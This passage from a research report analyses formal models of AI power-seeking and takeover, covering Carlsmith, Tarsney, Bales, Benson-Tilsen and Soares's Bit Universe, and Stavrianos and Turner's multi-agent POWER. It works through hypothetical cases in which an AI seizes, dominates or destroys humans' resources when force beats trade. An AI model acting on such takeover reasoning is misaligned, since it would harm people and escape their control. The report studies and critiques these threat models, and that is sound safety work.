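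Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live on the run. Carlsmith gives no utilities, but invented ones show how the factors interact. Suppose her present job is worth 0.6, life on the run with the money 0.9, and failure 0.1, and her dislike of lying and stealing subtracts 0.1 from success. Stealing is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success were above about 71%. If success were certain and she found a method that did not trouble her conscience, stealing would be worth 0.9, and she would stay honest only if her job were worth more than that.

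Carlsmith makes the same point about an AI system that could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Such a system would not need to worry about failure, and it could probably find a route that its scruples do not rule out. Even a slight preference for having taken over would then be enough. He suggests that much of the classic literature assumes this case, which is why its arguments can move so quickly from "power would be useful" to "the system will seize it". If takeover is hard, anyone making the argument has to address each of the other parts. Scruples may also constrain the system more than the classic argument allows. Carlsmith says in a footnote that if developers could instil a long list of prohibitions, including ones against lying, hacking and manipulation, these might block most routes.

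Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligent system would have this kind of advantage if AI progress were extremely fast. It is not obvious since other capable AI systems would already exist, and a takeover might need several of them to cooperate. If their goals differ, a deal between them leaves each with a smaller share, and one has to explain why they would not prefer a deal in which humans also keep a meaningful share.

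All this concerns takeover, which by definition leaves other people with less power, whereas Tarsney's definition of total control does not require this.

### The pizza example

Tarsney imagines a group ordering a pizza together. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they would go along with anyone who suggested different toppings. Each of them can therefore bring about any possible order with certainty. They all have total control at the same time, so power in Tarsney's sense is not inherently rivalrous.

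If Alice, a member of the group, asks for anchovies, she gets them, because Bob, another member, would have asked for nothing special. Bob can get pineapple in the same way. Each therefore has total control, but if they insist on different pizzas at the same time, at least one of them will be disappointed.

Now suppose Bob comes to hate anchovies and would object to them. Alice loses power because she can no longer get an anchovy pizza. Bob gains none, because Alice would already have agreed to whatever he asked for. This is blocking, even though Bob did not intend to reduce Alice's power. If the ordering rules stay fixed, a change in Bob's behaviour can raise or lower Alice's power without affecting his own, because his power depends on how she would behave.

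This kind of power is a conditional ability, meaning that it depends on what other people would actually do. A decision tree for Alice alone can record only conditional abilities, because it includes Bob only as part of her environment, as a Markov decision process would. Finding out what Alice could still do if Bob turned against her requires a different measure.

### Guarantees

Alice can guarantee a set of outcomes X if she has a strategy that puts the outcome in X whatever Bob does. Guarantees are rivalrous because if Alice can guarantee X, Bob cannot guarantee any set Y that has no outcome in common with X. If Bob had a strategy that guaranteed such a Y, and they both used these strategies, the outcome would have to be in both X and Y, which is impossible.

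It follows that Alice and Bob cannot both be able to guarantee each pizza on the menu. If Alice could guarantee an anchovy pizza and Bob could guarantee a pineapple one, the two sets would not overlap, which the proof rules out. If Alice can guarantee each pizza, every set Bob can guarantee must contain all of them, so he can guarantee only that they will get some pizza. Likewise, if Alice can guarantee at least a 70% chance of anchovies, Bob cannot guarantee more than a 30% chance of avoiding them.

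Guarantees have a long history in social choice theory, which studies how groups make decisions. An effectivity function lists, for each group of people, every set of outcomes that the group can guarantee will contain the final result. *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* (1982) uses these functions to describe the power of coalitions in voting committees. *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) builds a formal logic for claims about what a coalition can guarantee. Effectivity functions can also represent legal rights. *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms* (Peleg and Peters, 2010) describes a theory by Peter Gärdenfors in which a group has a right to a set of outcomes if the law entitles it to a result within that set.

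*Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) gives an example in which two people each own a white shirt and a blue shirt, and each has the right to choose which to wear. Of the four possible outcomes, one person can guarantee one of the two in which her shirt is white, and the other can guarantee one of the two in which his is white. These two sets overlap in the outcome where both wear white. Neither person can choose the other's shirt, so the overlap rule does limit them, but people who care only about their own clothes would not notice the limit.

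The rule limits how much two people can guarantee at once, but one person can still gain without the other losing. If a machine had been handing out the shirts at random, letting people choose would give both of them guarantees that nobody had before, so total power would grow.

Peleg also considers what happens if one of them gets dressed second, after seeing the other's shirt. The second person can now guarantee that the shirts match, or that they differ. The first can still choose her own colour, so she has lost nothing that she could force with certainty. But suppose she wants the shirts to match and he wants them to differ, as in matching pennies. When they chose at the same time, she could guarantee an even chance of a match by tossing a coin. Now he can always wear the other colour, so her guaranteed chance falls to zero. Whether the change counts as growth or seizure therefore depends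 on whether the measure of power includes guaranteed probabilities.

Groups can often guarantee more than their members can alone. In an example Peleg takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, Angelina can stay single, marry Edwin or marry a judge. She can guarantee that she stays single, and each man can guarantee that she does not marry him. Only Angelina and Edwin together can guarantee that they marry. If both men would accept her, Angelina is in the same position as the pizza eaters, because she can bring about any of the three outcomes but can guarantee only one of them alone.

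If two groups have no members in common, and one can force the result into X and the other into Y, together they can force it into the overlap of X and Y. This property is called superadditivity. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2010) credit Hervé Moulin and Peleg with proofs that an effectivity function describes some possible set of rules exactly when it is superadditive and monotone, meaning that a group able to force the result into a set can also force it into any larger set that contains it. So these conditions are the only general limits on how rules can distribute guarantees. They allow dictatorship, but also many arrangements in which everyone can guarantee something that matters to them.

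### Is power partly rivalrous?

Tarsney conjectures that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other. He reasons that one person has the power to get the outcome they want only if others lack the power to prevent it. He infers that an agent seeking power under these conditions will also try to disempower others to some extent. He leaves the formal investigation to later work.

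The overlap proof shows that his reason is correct as a claim about guarantees. But the proof does not depend on what anyone wants or whether they defer. Alice and Bob could not both guarantee every pizza even if they always agreed about toppings. Disagreement matters because it gives them a reason to care who holds the guarantee.

Conditional abilities behave differently even among stubborn people. Suppose Alice insists on mushrooms, Bob insists on anchovies, and they get no pizza unless they agree. Alice can then bring about an anchovy pizza or no pizza, and Bob can bring about a mushroom pizza or no pizza. If Bob instead agrees to whatever Alice wants, her power grows, but his stays the same, because she still insists on mushrooms and he could not have got anchovies by holding out. Tarsney is right that two stubborn people cannot both have total control, since each one's refusal to defer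 reduces the other's power, but one can still gain power without the other losing any.

The conjecture works best when people want incompatible outcomes and each wants to be able to guarantee their own. Wanting different things is not enough for a conflict. The two people choosing shirts can each wear what they like, even if their tastes differ and neither intends to defer to the other.

Concluding that a power-seeking agent will also seek to disempower others requires the further premise that reducing their power is the easiest way for it to get what it wants. The pizza eaters have no reason to reduce each other's power while they expect the others to go along. If Alice came to doubt that Bob would keep deferring, she might want a guarantee, and getting one would mean removing his ability to stop her.

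### Three senses of disempowerment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks whether people would lose power if AI systems gained a great deal of it. He distinguishes power over people from power to do things, which need not come at anyone's expense, and argues that a quick "yes" confuses the two. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential while other people, now healthier, can also do more.

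Bales then distinguishes three ways people might lose power. Domination means that AI systems have illegitimate power over people. The power must be illegitimate because a good basketball coach has power over a team without disempowering it, if the players consent and benefit. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form social connections. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses the influence it would otherwise have had over the direction of civilisation.

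Whether a system with near-total control disempowers people depends on the kind of control it has. If it had control only because people happened to go along with its suggestions, as in the pizza example, and they could stop whenever they liked, none of the three kinds of disempowerment would follow. The worrying case is a system that can guarantee nearly any outcome whatever people do.

Domination is the sense that follows most directly in that case. A system that can guarantee nearly any outcome can make people act against their will, and they have almost no means of making it respect their interests. Bales counts such power as domination even if the system never uses it, though he concentrates on cases where it does. He suggests a system might use it to benefit from people's labour or to stop them from interfering. Both reasons are weaker for a system with near-total control, which may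 have little to gain from human work and little to fear from human resistance. His argument for active domination works best for systems strong enough to control people but not strong enough to ignore them. Even those systems might prefer trade, because people could retaliate against force, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

Whether a system with near-total control would incapacitate people depends on its goals. Bales thinks incapacitation is more likely if those goals cover large areas and long periods, because the system might then take resources that people need, even if the people posed no threat and had nothing to offer it. A system with a modest goal might leave enough for everyone. Bales thinks it is an open question whether AI systems will have such far-reaching goals, and he considers the existing arguments for the most radical kinds of disempowerment speculative.

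Disenfranchisement falls in between. If a system can guarantee nearly any future for civilisation, then by the overlap proof people can guarantee almost nothing about that future. They could still influence it if the system chose to carry out their decisions, but the system could withdraw this conditional ability. If the system did not defer to them, they would be disenfranchised however well they lived.

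Bales illustrates this with a future in which people keep most of Earth's resources and build a flourishing society, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way for their own civilisation. People need not have lost anything compared with today, since they have no say over the rest of the galaxy now. But his definition compares their influence with what they would otherwise have had. If people would have settled the galaxy without the AI systems, they have lost nearly all of that influence.

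## The resources-and-regions model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes an agent that can draw resources from places where people may live. Unlike the later POWER theorems and Tarsney's decision trees, its model keeps track of where an agent's resources come from. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to test Steve Omohundro's early argument for instrumental convergence and to answer critics who expected a highly capable AI system to trade with people or ignore them.

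### How the model works

The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region, and a region's next state depends only on its present state and the action taken there. The agent also has a pool of resources, including energy, matter, machines and techniques, which it can allocate among the regions or hold back. Some actions require particular resources, and an action may use resources up, return them or produce new ones.

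The agent can take as many steps as it likes before it stops. It then values the final state s by adding up a utility for each of the n regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's utility is the same in every state. It may still act there, but only to get resources for use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use "seizing resources" for any action that increases the agent's resources. Mining an empty asteroid would count, although in this report's terms it is growth. The term therefore means an absolute gain and does not imply a loss for anyone else.

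### The theorem

The proof relies on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch. This is a series of actions in one region that returns all the resources it uses and at some point produces new ones. They give the example of solar panels, which take energy to build and later pay it back. (Strictly, their definition requires every step to return what it uses, so panels that pay back only later do not quite fit.)

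Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions if it takes nothing from region i. Suppose there is a plan for the other regions and a cheap lunch in region i such that:

1. the cheap lunch uses only resources that the plan leaves free;
2. the cheap lunch supplies the extra resources the plan needs, when it needs them;
3. the plan gives the other regions a utility greater than u.

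If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy then includes at least one action that produces new resources there.

Region i contributes the same utility whatever happens to it, so the agent loses nothing by using it, and the plan yields more than u from the other regions. Any strategy that takes nothing from region i yields at most u from the others, so it cannot be optimal.

Another theorem covers an agent that cares about region i. If the region's best and worst states differ in utility by Δ, the conclusion still holds when the plan is worth more than u + Δ. The agent's concern for the region therefore protects it only if that concern outweighs what the agent could gain by using the region's resources elsewhere.

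The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, summarised the result in its announcement *New paper* (2015). It said that highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided that the resources are worth more than those used to extract them.

The theorem guarantees only one productive action in the region, which could be of any kind. Buying grain from the inhabitants would qualify if it brought in new resources. So the theorem does not by itself establish the paper's broader claim that rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". The paper's toy example comes closer to that claim.

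### The Bit Universe

In the Bit Universe, each region consists of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means permanently disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The agent wants as many 1s as possible but weights them by region, so a 1 in a region with weight 0.5 is worth half as much as a 1 in a region with weight 1.

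In a small case with m = 4, people live in the home region, which starts as 1111, and the agent is indifferent to it. An outer region has weight 1 and starts as 0000. The agent starts with no energy. If it leaves the home region alone, it has to burn two outer bits to turn the other two into 1s, which gives it a utility of 2. If it burns all four home bits instead, it can turn every outer bit into a 1 and get 4. That is the only way to get 4, so every optimal strategy destroys the home region completely.

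Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version. If the agent cares about every region except the home region, and those other regions contain at least m zeros, every optimal strategy burns all the home bits or all but one. Suppose two home bits remain at the end. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent could do better by burning a home bit to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains elsewhere, the agent must have burned a bit there, because the home region has not supplied enough energy to change m zeros. It could have done better by burning one of the two home bits instead and using the other to make sure that the spared bit ended up as a 1.

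Giving the home region some weight changes the small case as follows.

| Weight of the home region | Utility if the agent leaves it alone | Utility if the agent burns all of it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | Burn |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4 | Burn |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 4 | Leave alone |

The theorem about agents that care gives the same threshold. With weight w, the home region's best and worst states differ by 4w, and 4 is greater than 2 + 4w only when w is below 0.5.

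The last row is an exception to the paper's remark that the agent never leaves the home region alone, whatever its values. The remark holds if the home region starts with several 0s, because the agent will either burn them or change them. But an agent has no reason to interfere with a region that it cares enough about and already likes as it is.

### Whose options fall

If the inhabitants could set the home bits themselves, four working bits would give them 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, and burning all four would leave only one. By this measure, the agent's energy gain counts as seizure because it reduces the inhabitants' options.

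We had to add those options, however, because the paper gives the inhabitants none. The inhabitants are only part of the environment, as other agents are in a Markov decision process. In the Bit Universe, they cannot guard their bits, sell energy to the agent or make new bits if it leaves them alone. The general model can include their reactions in how a region changes, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this works only if the agent can predict the outcome of its actions in regions that contain other agents.

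The inhabitants also cannot threaten an agent that stays away, because events in the home region can affect other regions only through resources the agent allocates there or gets from it. So the agent never has a reason to attack people before they become dangerous. It would harm them only to extract resources or to make their region the way it wants.

Thorstad finds it plausible but unsurprising that an agent indifferent to people would treat them badly. He says he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He also objects that the paper gives no reason to expect the agent to place a low weight on the region where people live. Human designers would presumably choose a high weight, and the agent would then move resources into that region from others.

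The Bit Universe supports Thorstad's point about the resources. Suppose the home region starts as 1010 and has a weight of 2. The agent then burns outer bits for the energy to turn the home region into 1111. If the inhabitants wanted to keep 1010, they have lost it, even though every bit still works and their region can still take all 16 patterns. Designers would have to get right what the agent wants for the region as well as how much weight it gives the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect a mismatch because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, but Thorstad is right that their theorems do not establish that there will be one.

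Thorstad also suggests ways to make agents resist harmful trade-offs, such as imposing moral constraints or scaling down an action's utility according to the probability that people would judge it catastrophic. An agent with a rule against theft does not fit easily into the model, because utility depends only on the final state, not on how the agent reached it. One could record each theft in the state of the region where it happened, but then the agent would no longer be indifferent to that region.

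In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney argues more generally that results depending on separate regions and particular rules for resources can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. Because the regions are separate, the model also leaves out people who lose power as a side effect of what happens elsewhere. For example, a factory in one region cannot poison a river in the next.

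### Exchange and resistance

Some critics thought that trade would protect people. Mark Waser argued that cooperation and trade are useful for most goals, and J. Storrs Hall argued that powerful AI systems would behave ethically in order to gain from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent will trade only as long as trade gains it more than force would.

An example, which is not from the paper, shows how the agent's best option depends on the numbers. Suppose an agent is indifferent to the people in a region, and taking their resources yields 10 but uses up 3. Peaceful exchange, where possible, yields 8 after subtracting what the agent gives in return. If the inhabitants resist, taking their resources uses up 6 instead of 3. Leaving them alone yields 0.

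| What the inhabitants can do | Net gain from seizure | Net gain from exchange | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | Not available | Seizure |
| Resist | 4 | Not available | Seizure |
| Trade | 7 | 8 | Exchange |
| Trade and resist | 4 | 8 | Exchange |

With these numbers, the possibility of exchange is enough to prevent seizure, but resistance alone is not, because it would have to raise the cost of seizure above 10. Resistance matters more when trade is less profitable. If exchange yielded only 5, the agent would seize the resources when seizure cost 3 but trade when it cost 6.

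A stronger agent might do better by seizure than by exchange. If it could take everything while losing only 1, seizure would yield 9, compared with 8 from exchange. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have this case in mind when they say that Waser's view is reasonable only if the machine is not much more powerful than the human race as a whole.

The agent's choice also depends on what it can get later. Suppose exchange yields 5 a year, and seizure yields 7 once but leaves nobody to produce anything more. Two years of exchange yield 10, so an agent that can wait will trade. But even a patient agent would seize the region if it could run it alone and make 7 every year, so the inhabitants are safer when the agent cannot easily replace them.

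Exchange need not leave people better off than they were. Suppose the agent offers nothing and demands 8 of the inhabitants' 10 units in return for leaving them alone. If they agree, the agent gains 8 units without a fight and they keep 2, which is better than losing everything but 8 fewer than they would have if the agent weren't there. Being able to resist could help them even if they never had to fight. If it cut the agent's gain from attacking to 4, they could offer 5 and the agent would still do better to accept.

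Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, applied a similar model to land disputes between white settlers and Native Americans. According to The American Conservative, the choice between fighting and negotiating depended on their relative costs. Better weapons on one side made fighting easier and violence more likely, while clear land rights that other tribes recognised made negotiation easier. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article, treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, after which disputes were usually settled by warfare. This history fits the idea that people who trade when force is difficult may stop when it becomes easy. But frequent treaties do not show that the exchanges were fair, because a tribe may have signed under the threat of something worse.

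### Abundance elsewhere

The physicist Frank Tipler offered a different reason for optimism, arguing that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent with plenty of resources elsewhere may still strip the Earth, unless doing so takes more resources than it yields. They doubt that it would, because a square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries on average about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. Ten days of sunlight therefore supply about as much energy as that living matter contains, so an agent that stayed for years would gain far more from occupying the land than from burning what was on it.

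The agent in the model cares only about the final state and has no deadline, so it could use the asteroids first, but that would only delay its use of the Earth.

But this reply assumes that the agent still has a use for more resources, which is the theorem's third condition. For example, the Bit Universe might have a home region at 1111, an outer region at 0000, and an empty region of four bits to which the agent is indifferent. Burning the empty region provides enough energy to turn all the outer bits into 1s. If the agent is also indifferent to the home region, it could equally well burn that, and the model does not predict which it will choose. If the agent gives the home region a weight of just 0.01, it will burn the empty region, because that gives a utility of 4.04, while burning the home region gives 4. If there were two outer regions with eight zeros between them, the agent would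 want the energy from both the home and the empty region, and would burn the home region despite this small weight.

The agent wants energy for the same reason in both cases, and it takes the inhabitants' energy only when the empty region does not hold enough. The theorem therefore does not show that an agent will take from others just because it wants more options. In this model, the agent seizes people's resources when it is indifferent or nearly indifferent to the people, still has a use for the resources, and would use up less by extracting them than by trading for them.

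## POWER in games with several players

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) gives every player goals and choices of their own, which the people in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model lack. Its definition makes it possible to add up the players' POWER and check whether one player's gain has to be another's loss.

### The definition

Stavrianos and Turner use a Bayesian game, in which players may be unsure of one another's goals. It has three stages:

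1. Each player i draws a type tᵢ, which determines its goal. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is, but each player sees only its own type.
2. All the players choose their actions at the same time.
3. Player i receives a reward rᵢ(tᵢ, a), which depends on its own type and on the list a of everyone's actions.

A strategy gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every type a player might have. Let σ be the set of all the players' strategies and σ₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone except player i. If player i has type tᵢ and takes action aᵢ, its expected reward is fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ). Its POWER is then

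POWER(i, σ) = E[ max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ],

where the maximum is over player i's actions and E is the average over its types. In words, a player's POWER is what it could expect to get by responding as well as possible to the others' strategies, averaged over the goals it might have.

Stavrianos and Turner give the example of a team project, which one member might want to finish quickly, do well, or use to show off her own work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice is equally likely to want speed or polish, and her only colleague always rushes. If she wants speed, she can get a result worth 1. If she wants polish, the best she can manage alone is worth 0.4. Her POWER is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. It would still be 0.7 if she did no work, because the formula does not include her own strategy. Her POWER would fall if her colleague began to sabotage the project.

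Turner says in the comments that he first thought of power in games as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts, which would have been close to the guarantees in the pizza example. He decided this was not quite right, and the published definition takes the other players' strategies as given. POWER in a game is therefore an ability that depends on those strategies, and each of the pizza eaters has as much of it as possible while the others defer. Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, pointed out the drawback that one now has to work out what the other players will do.

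The definition also leaves out any influence a player has over the others' strategies. Turner's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel can bully the other into swerving. Turner regards this as a kind of power but places it outside the scope of the work.

### The constant-sum theorem

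Suppose the players' rewards add up to the same number c for every combination of types and actions. Stavrianos and Turner prove that the players' POWER then adds up to at least c, with equality if and only if the strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' for every type the player might have.

The proof compares what each player could get with what it actually gets. Let Uᵢ(σ) be player i's expected payoff if every player follows σ.

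1. For any type, the best action yields at least as much as the player's actual strategy, because an average over actions cannot exceed the largest value among them.
2. Averaging over types gives POWER(i, σ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ) for every player.
3. Adding these inequalities together shows that total POWER is at least the total expected payoff.
4. The payoffs add up to c in every outcome, so the total expected payoff is c. Total POWER is therefore at least c.
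5. The two totals are equal only if no player falls short in step 1 for any type that can occur. That is the definition of a Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

Total POWER can exceed c, as in matching pennies, where c is 1, each player has only one type, and Alice wins if the calls match.

| Alice's strategy | Bob's strategy | Alice's POWER | Bob's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
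| Random | Always heads | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If Alice and Bob both call at random, neither can do better than 0.5, so their POWER adds up to 1. If Bob always calls heads while Alice still calls at random, her POWER rises to 1, because she could win every time by calling heads too. Her expected payoff is still 0.5 because she isn't using Bob's predictability, and Bob's POWER is still 0.5 because her calls are random. The total rises to 1.5 because the 0.5 Alice is failing to collect is counted twice, in her POWER because she could have it and in Bob's because he is getting it.

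Stavrianos and Turner give the example of two beginners playing chess. Only one of them will win, but both have the power to, because a perfect player who took either beginner's place would beat the other.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also commented on the post, found it odd that players in a constant-sum game have more total POWER the worse they play, since they are no better off on the whole. He suggested measuring "useful power", meaning a player's share of the total. Turner replied that it would be misleading to force a varying quantity into a constant sum. A share is a relative measure, so one player's gain would by definition be another's loss, even when both become able to do more. It is also a poor guide to who wins, since Alice and Bob have equal shares in the last row of the table but Alice wins every round.

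### What changes in a stag hunt

Only step 4 of the proof uses the constant-sum assumption. The rest holds in any game, so total POWER always equals the total expected payoff plus what the players forgo by not playing their best responses. At an equilibrium they forgo nothing, so each player's POWER equals its expected payoff, as Stavrianos notes in a later post, *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*. If the total payoff isn't constant, total POWER can differ between equilibria.

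In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who chooses hare always gets 3, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0.

| Alice hunts | Bob hunts | Alice's POWER | Bob's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | Hare | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Stag | Hare | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Stag | Stag | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The first and last rows are equilibria. Moving from the hare equilibrium to the stag equilibrium raises both hunters' POWER from 3 to 4, so neither gains at the other's expense.

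In the middle row, Alice has switched to stag. Bob's POWER rises to 4 because he could now join her, while hers stays at 3 until he switches too. A player's own strategy never affects its own POWER, so each hunter can change only the other's. If Alice abandons the stag hunt, Bob loses POWER and she gains none, which this report calls blocking.

This feature limits how far the theorem applies to seizure. When an agent takes its neighbour's land, it changes what both of them can do next. Modelling that requires a sequence of games, and Stavrianos and Turner left the extension to sequential decisions for future work. Even if every game in the sequence were constant-sum, the constant could change from one game to the next. For example, clearing a new plot might lead from a game with a total of 1 to one with a total of 2, and both players could then gain.

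In games with more than two players, several players can also gain POWER together when the payoffs have a constant total. Suppose there is a landowner who has no choices to make and loses whatever the two hunters get. The three payoffs now add up to 0, so the theorem applies. Moving from hare to stag still gives each hunter one more unit of POWER, and the landowner loses two. The theorem implies that someone else loses POWER when both hunters gain it, but not that the hunters are rivals.

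### Opposed goals

The constant-sum assumption restricts the players' goals as well as their payoffs. Suppose Alice's type changed while everyone else's stayed the same. The others' rewards for any given set of actions would not change, so hers could not change either, because the total is fixed. Each player can therefore have only one goal if the players' goals are independent of one another. Goals can vary only if they vary together, as when a coin toss decides whether Alice wants the pennies to match and Bob wants them to differ, or the other way round.

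The theorem covers only directly opposed goals. This matters because POWER is supposed to measure how well an agent could achieve many possible goals. An AI system that might have any of several goals, regardless of what people want, is not in a constant-sum game with them. Stavrianos had this case in mind when he described the wider aim of the work. He wrote in the comments that a general result on scarcity would give reason to expect an AI system with goals roughly unrelated to human goals to compete with humanity for POWER.

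### Does POWER become scarcer as agents improve?

Stavrianos and Turner propose a general principle, which they call power-scarcity, that gaining POWER in games with several players tends to come at another player's expense. They also suggest that POWER becomes increasingly scarce as agents get smarter and take the opportunities available to them.

They connect this with a conjecture from Turner's (2020) *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A catastrophe here is an event that destroys an agent's ability to get what it wants. Turner argues that people can still achieve a good future as long as they keep control of it, and that an agent realistically has a reason to take that control only if it wants power for its own goal. He allows exceptions for an agent that does best by doing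 nothing, which would cause no catastrophe, and for one that values harming people, which would cause a catastrophe for a different reason.

In Turner's illustration, two agents called Ogre and Giant each want as much power as they can get. Most of Ogre's possible goals need resources that Giant keeps Ogre from using, so Ogre could gain by deposing Giant. Turner expects such agents to coexist for a while and come into conflict once they are capable enough. The constant-sum theorem seems to fit this expectation, because total POWER is high when players make mistakes and falls to its minimum when they make none.

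But "scarce" can mean either that total POWER is small or that one player can gain POWER only if another loses it. The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. While both cooperate, each has POWER of 3, because each could defect against a cooperator. Once both take the opportunity to defect, each has POWER of 1. Total POWER falls from 6 to 2, but nobody's POWER rises. In the stag hunt, the total can rise. If Alice is already hunting stag, Bob does better by joining her, which raises the total from 7 to 8.

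Even in a constant-sum game, taking an opportunity need not reduce total POWER. In the matching pennies example, Bob always calls heads and Alice calls at random. If Alice notices and starts calling heads every time, she wins every round but becomes predictable, so Bob's POWER rises from 0.5 to 1 and the total rises from 1.5 to 2. If Bob then switches to tails, Alice can do the same, and they can keep switching indefinitely while the total stays at 2. The theorem establishes that the total is lowest at equilibrium, but not that each improvement brings the players closer to it. Stavrianos later summarized the effect by saying that better actions leave a player's own POWER unchanged and lower the opponents'. The first part is always true, but here Alice's better action raises Bob's POWER.

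A low total would not be a catastrophe for any player either. In matching pennies, Bob's POWER cannot fall below 0.5, however clever Alice is, because he can call at random. More generally, in a finite two-player constant-sum game where each player has one type, the rules set a minimum for each player's POWER. This minimum may be very low if the rules are bad for that player, but a more capable opponent cannot lower it. A person might still get less than this minimum, because POWER assumes that a player can find its best response. Turner's conjecture concerns agents that change the situation itself, for instance by taking land that others depend on, so it needs a model in which the rules can change.

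When a commenter asked whether power-scarcity holds outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos replied that this was a conjecture and that they had proved only limiting cases. The commenter accepted that it might hold for games but had been thinking about life, where there is no fixed list of moves and people can think of new ones. The invention of futures contracts, for example, may have given people options that nobody had before.

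### Is the theorem obvious?

Shimi wrote that the post underwhelmed him. He thought the theorem cleanly formalized the already obvious point that when one player gets better at a constant-sum game, the others have less room to get what they want.

Turner answered that the result had not been obvious to him. He had expected the players' POWER to always add up to a constant, and he did not believe the theorem at first when Stavrianos proposed it. He was most excited about being able to prove an intuition he already held, that when goals conflict, one person's gain in power must at some point be another's loss. The proof also uses a notion of power that mirrors the one in the single-agent theorems.

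Shimi then reread the proof and realised he had missed why the total can exceed the constant. Several players may each be able to gain a lot if the others do not react. He said he was now a bit more excited about the definition, but still thought the post included too little about why the definition mattered.

Turner is right that POWER behaves surprisingly away from equilibrium, and his own mistaken guess is good evidence of this. But he was mainly interested in the claim that one player's gain is another's loss, and on that point Shimi's objection is more convincing. At equilibrium, POWER equals expected payoff, so saying that total POWER is constant only repeats the assumption that total payoff is constant. To learn when power is scarce, one would have to derive scarcity from an assumption weaker than directly opposed payoffs.

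### Linking scarcity to how far goals agree

The follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), set out to do this. It treats constant-sum games as one extreme, where players are as unaligned as possible, and common-payoff games as the other. It aimed to define a measure of alignment for every game in between and then relate that measure to the scarcity of POWER.

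The measure comes from comparing three totals:

total payoff now ≤ highest total payoff in any outcome ≤ sum of each player's own highest payoff.

The first gap is what the players lose by coordinating badly. The second is what they lose because they cannot all have their favourite outcome at once, and the post uses it to measure misalignment. The alignment score α is the middle total minus the last one, so it is 0 when a single outcome is best for everybody and negative otherwise.

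In the prisoner's dilemma, the highest total is 4 and the players' separate maximums add up to 6, so α is −2. Matching pennies also scores −2 if the payoffs are 1 and −1, but the post attributes the equal scores to arbitrary choices of payoff size. With payoffs of 1 and 0, matching pennies would score −1. Adding a wonderful but implausible outcome, like winning a lottery, also changes the score, because α doesn't depend on what the players are likely to do.

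The project produced a candidate measure, but the post does not claim it is the right one. The post lists how to connect this measure to POWER among its open questions.

The stag hunt suggests why the link is hard to find. Both hunters like hunting stag together best, so α is 0, the highest possible score, but total POWER is 8 at one equilibrium and 6 at the other. Total POWER can differ between equilibria even when the players' payoffs are identical. Suppose the two plug manufacturers from the start of this report get 2 each if both make round plugs, 1 each if both make square ones, and nothing if the plugs do not fit. Total POWER is then 4 if they settle on round plugs and 2 if they settle on square ones. Stavrianos and Turner had suspected that with identical rewards, total POWER would equal the sum of each player's best-case POWER. That is true at the round-plug equilibrium but not at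 the square-plug one.

A score that depends only on the game cannot predict total POWER in these cases, because the game is the same at both equilibria. Predicting it also requires knowing which equilibrium the players will reach. This difficulty does not arise in two-player constant-sum games, because all their equilibria give each player the same expected payoff.

Turner put the question of measuring alignment to other researchers in *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal-form games?* and accepted an answer by Vanessa Kosoy. Her measure looks at how the players actually behave. Holding Alice's strategy fixed, Bob's alignment with her is

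(what Alice gets − the least Bob could leave her) / (the most Bob could give her − the least Bob could leave her).

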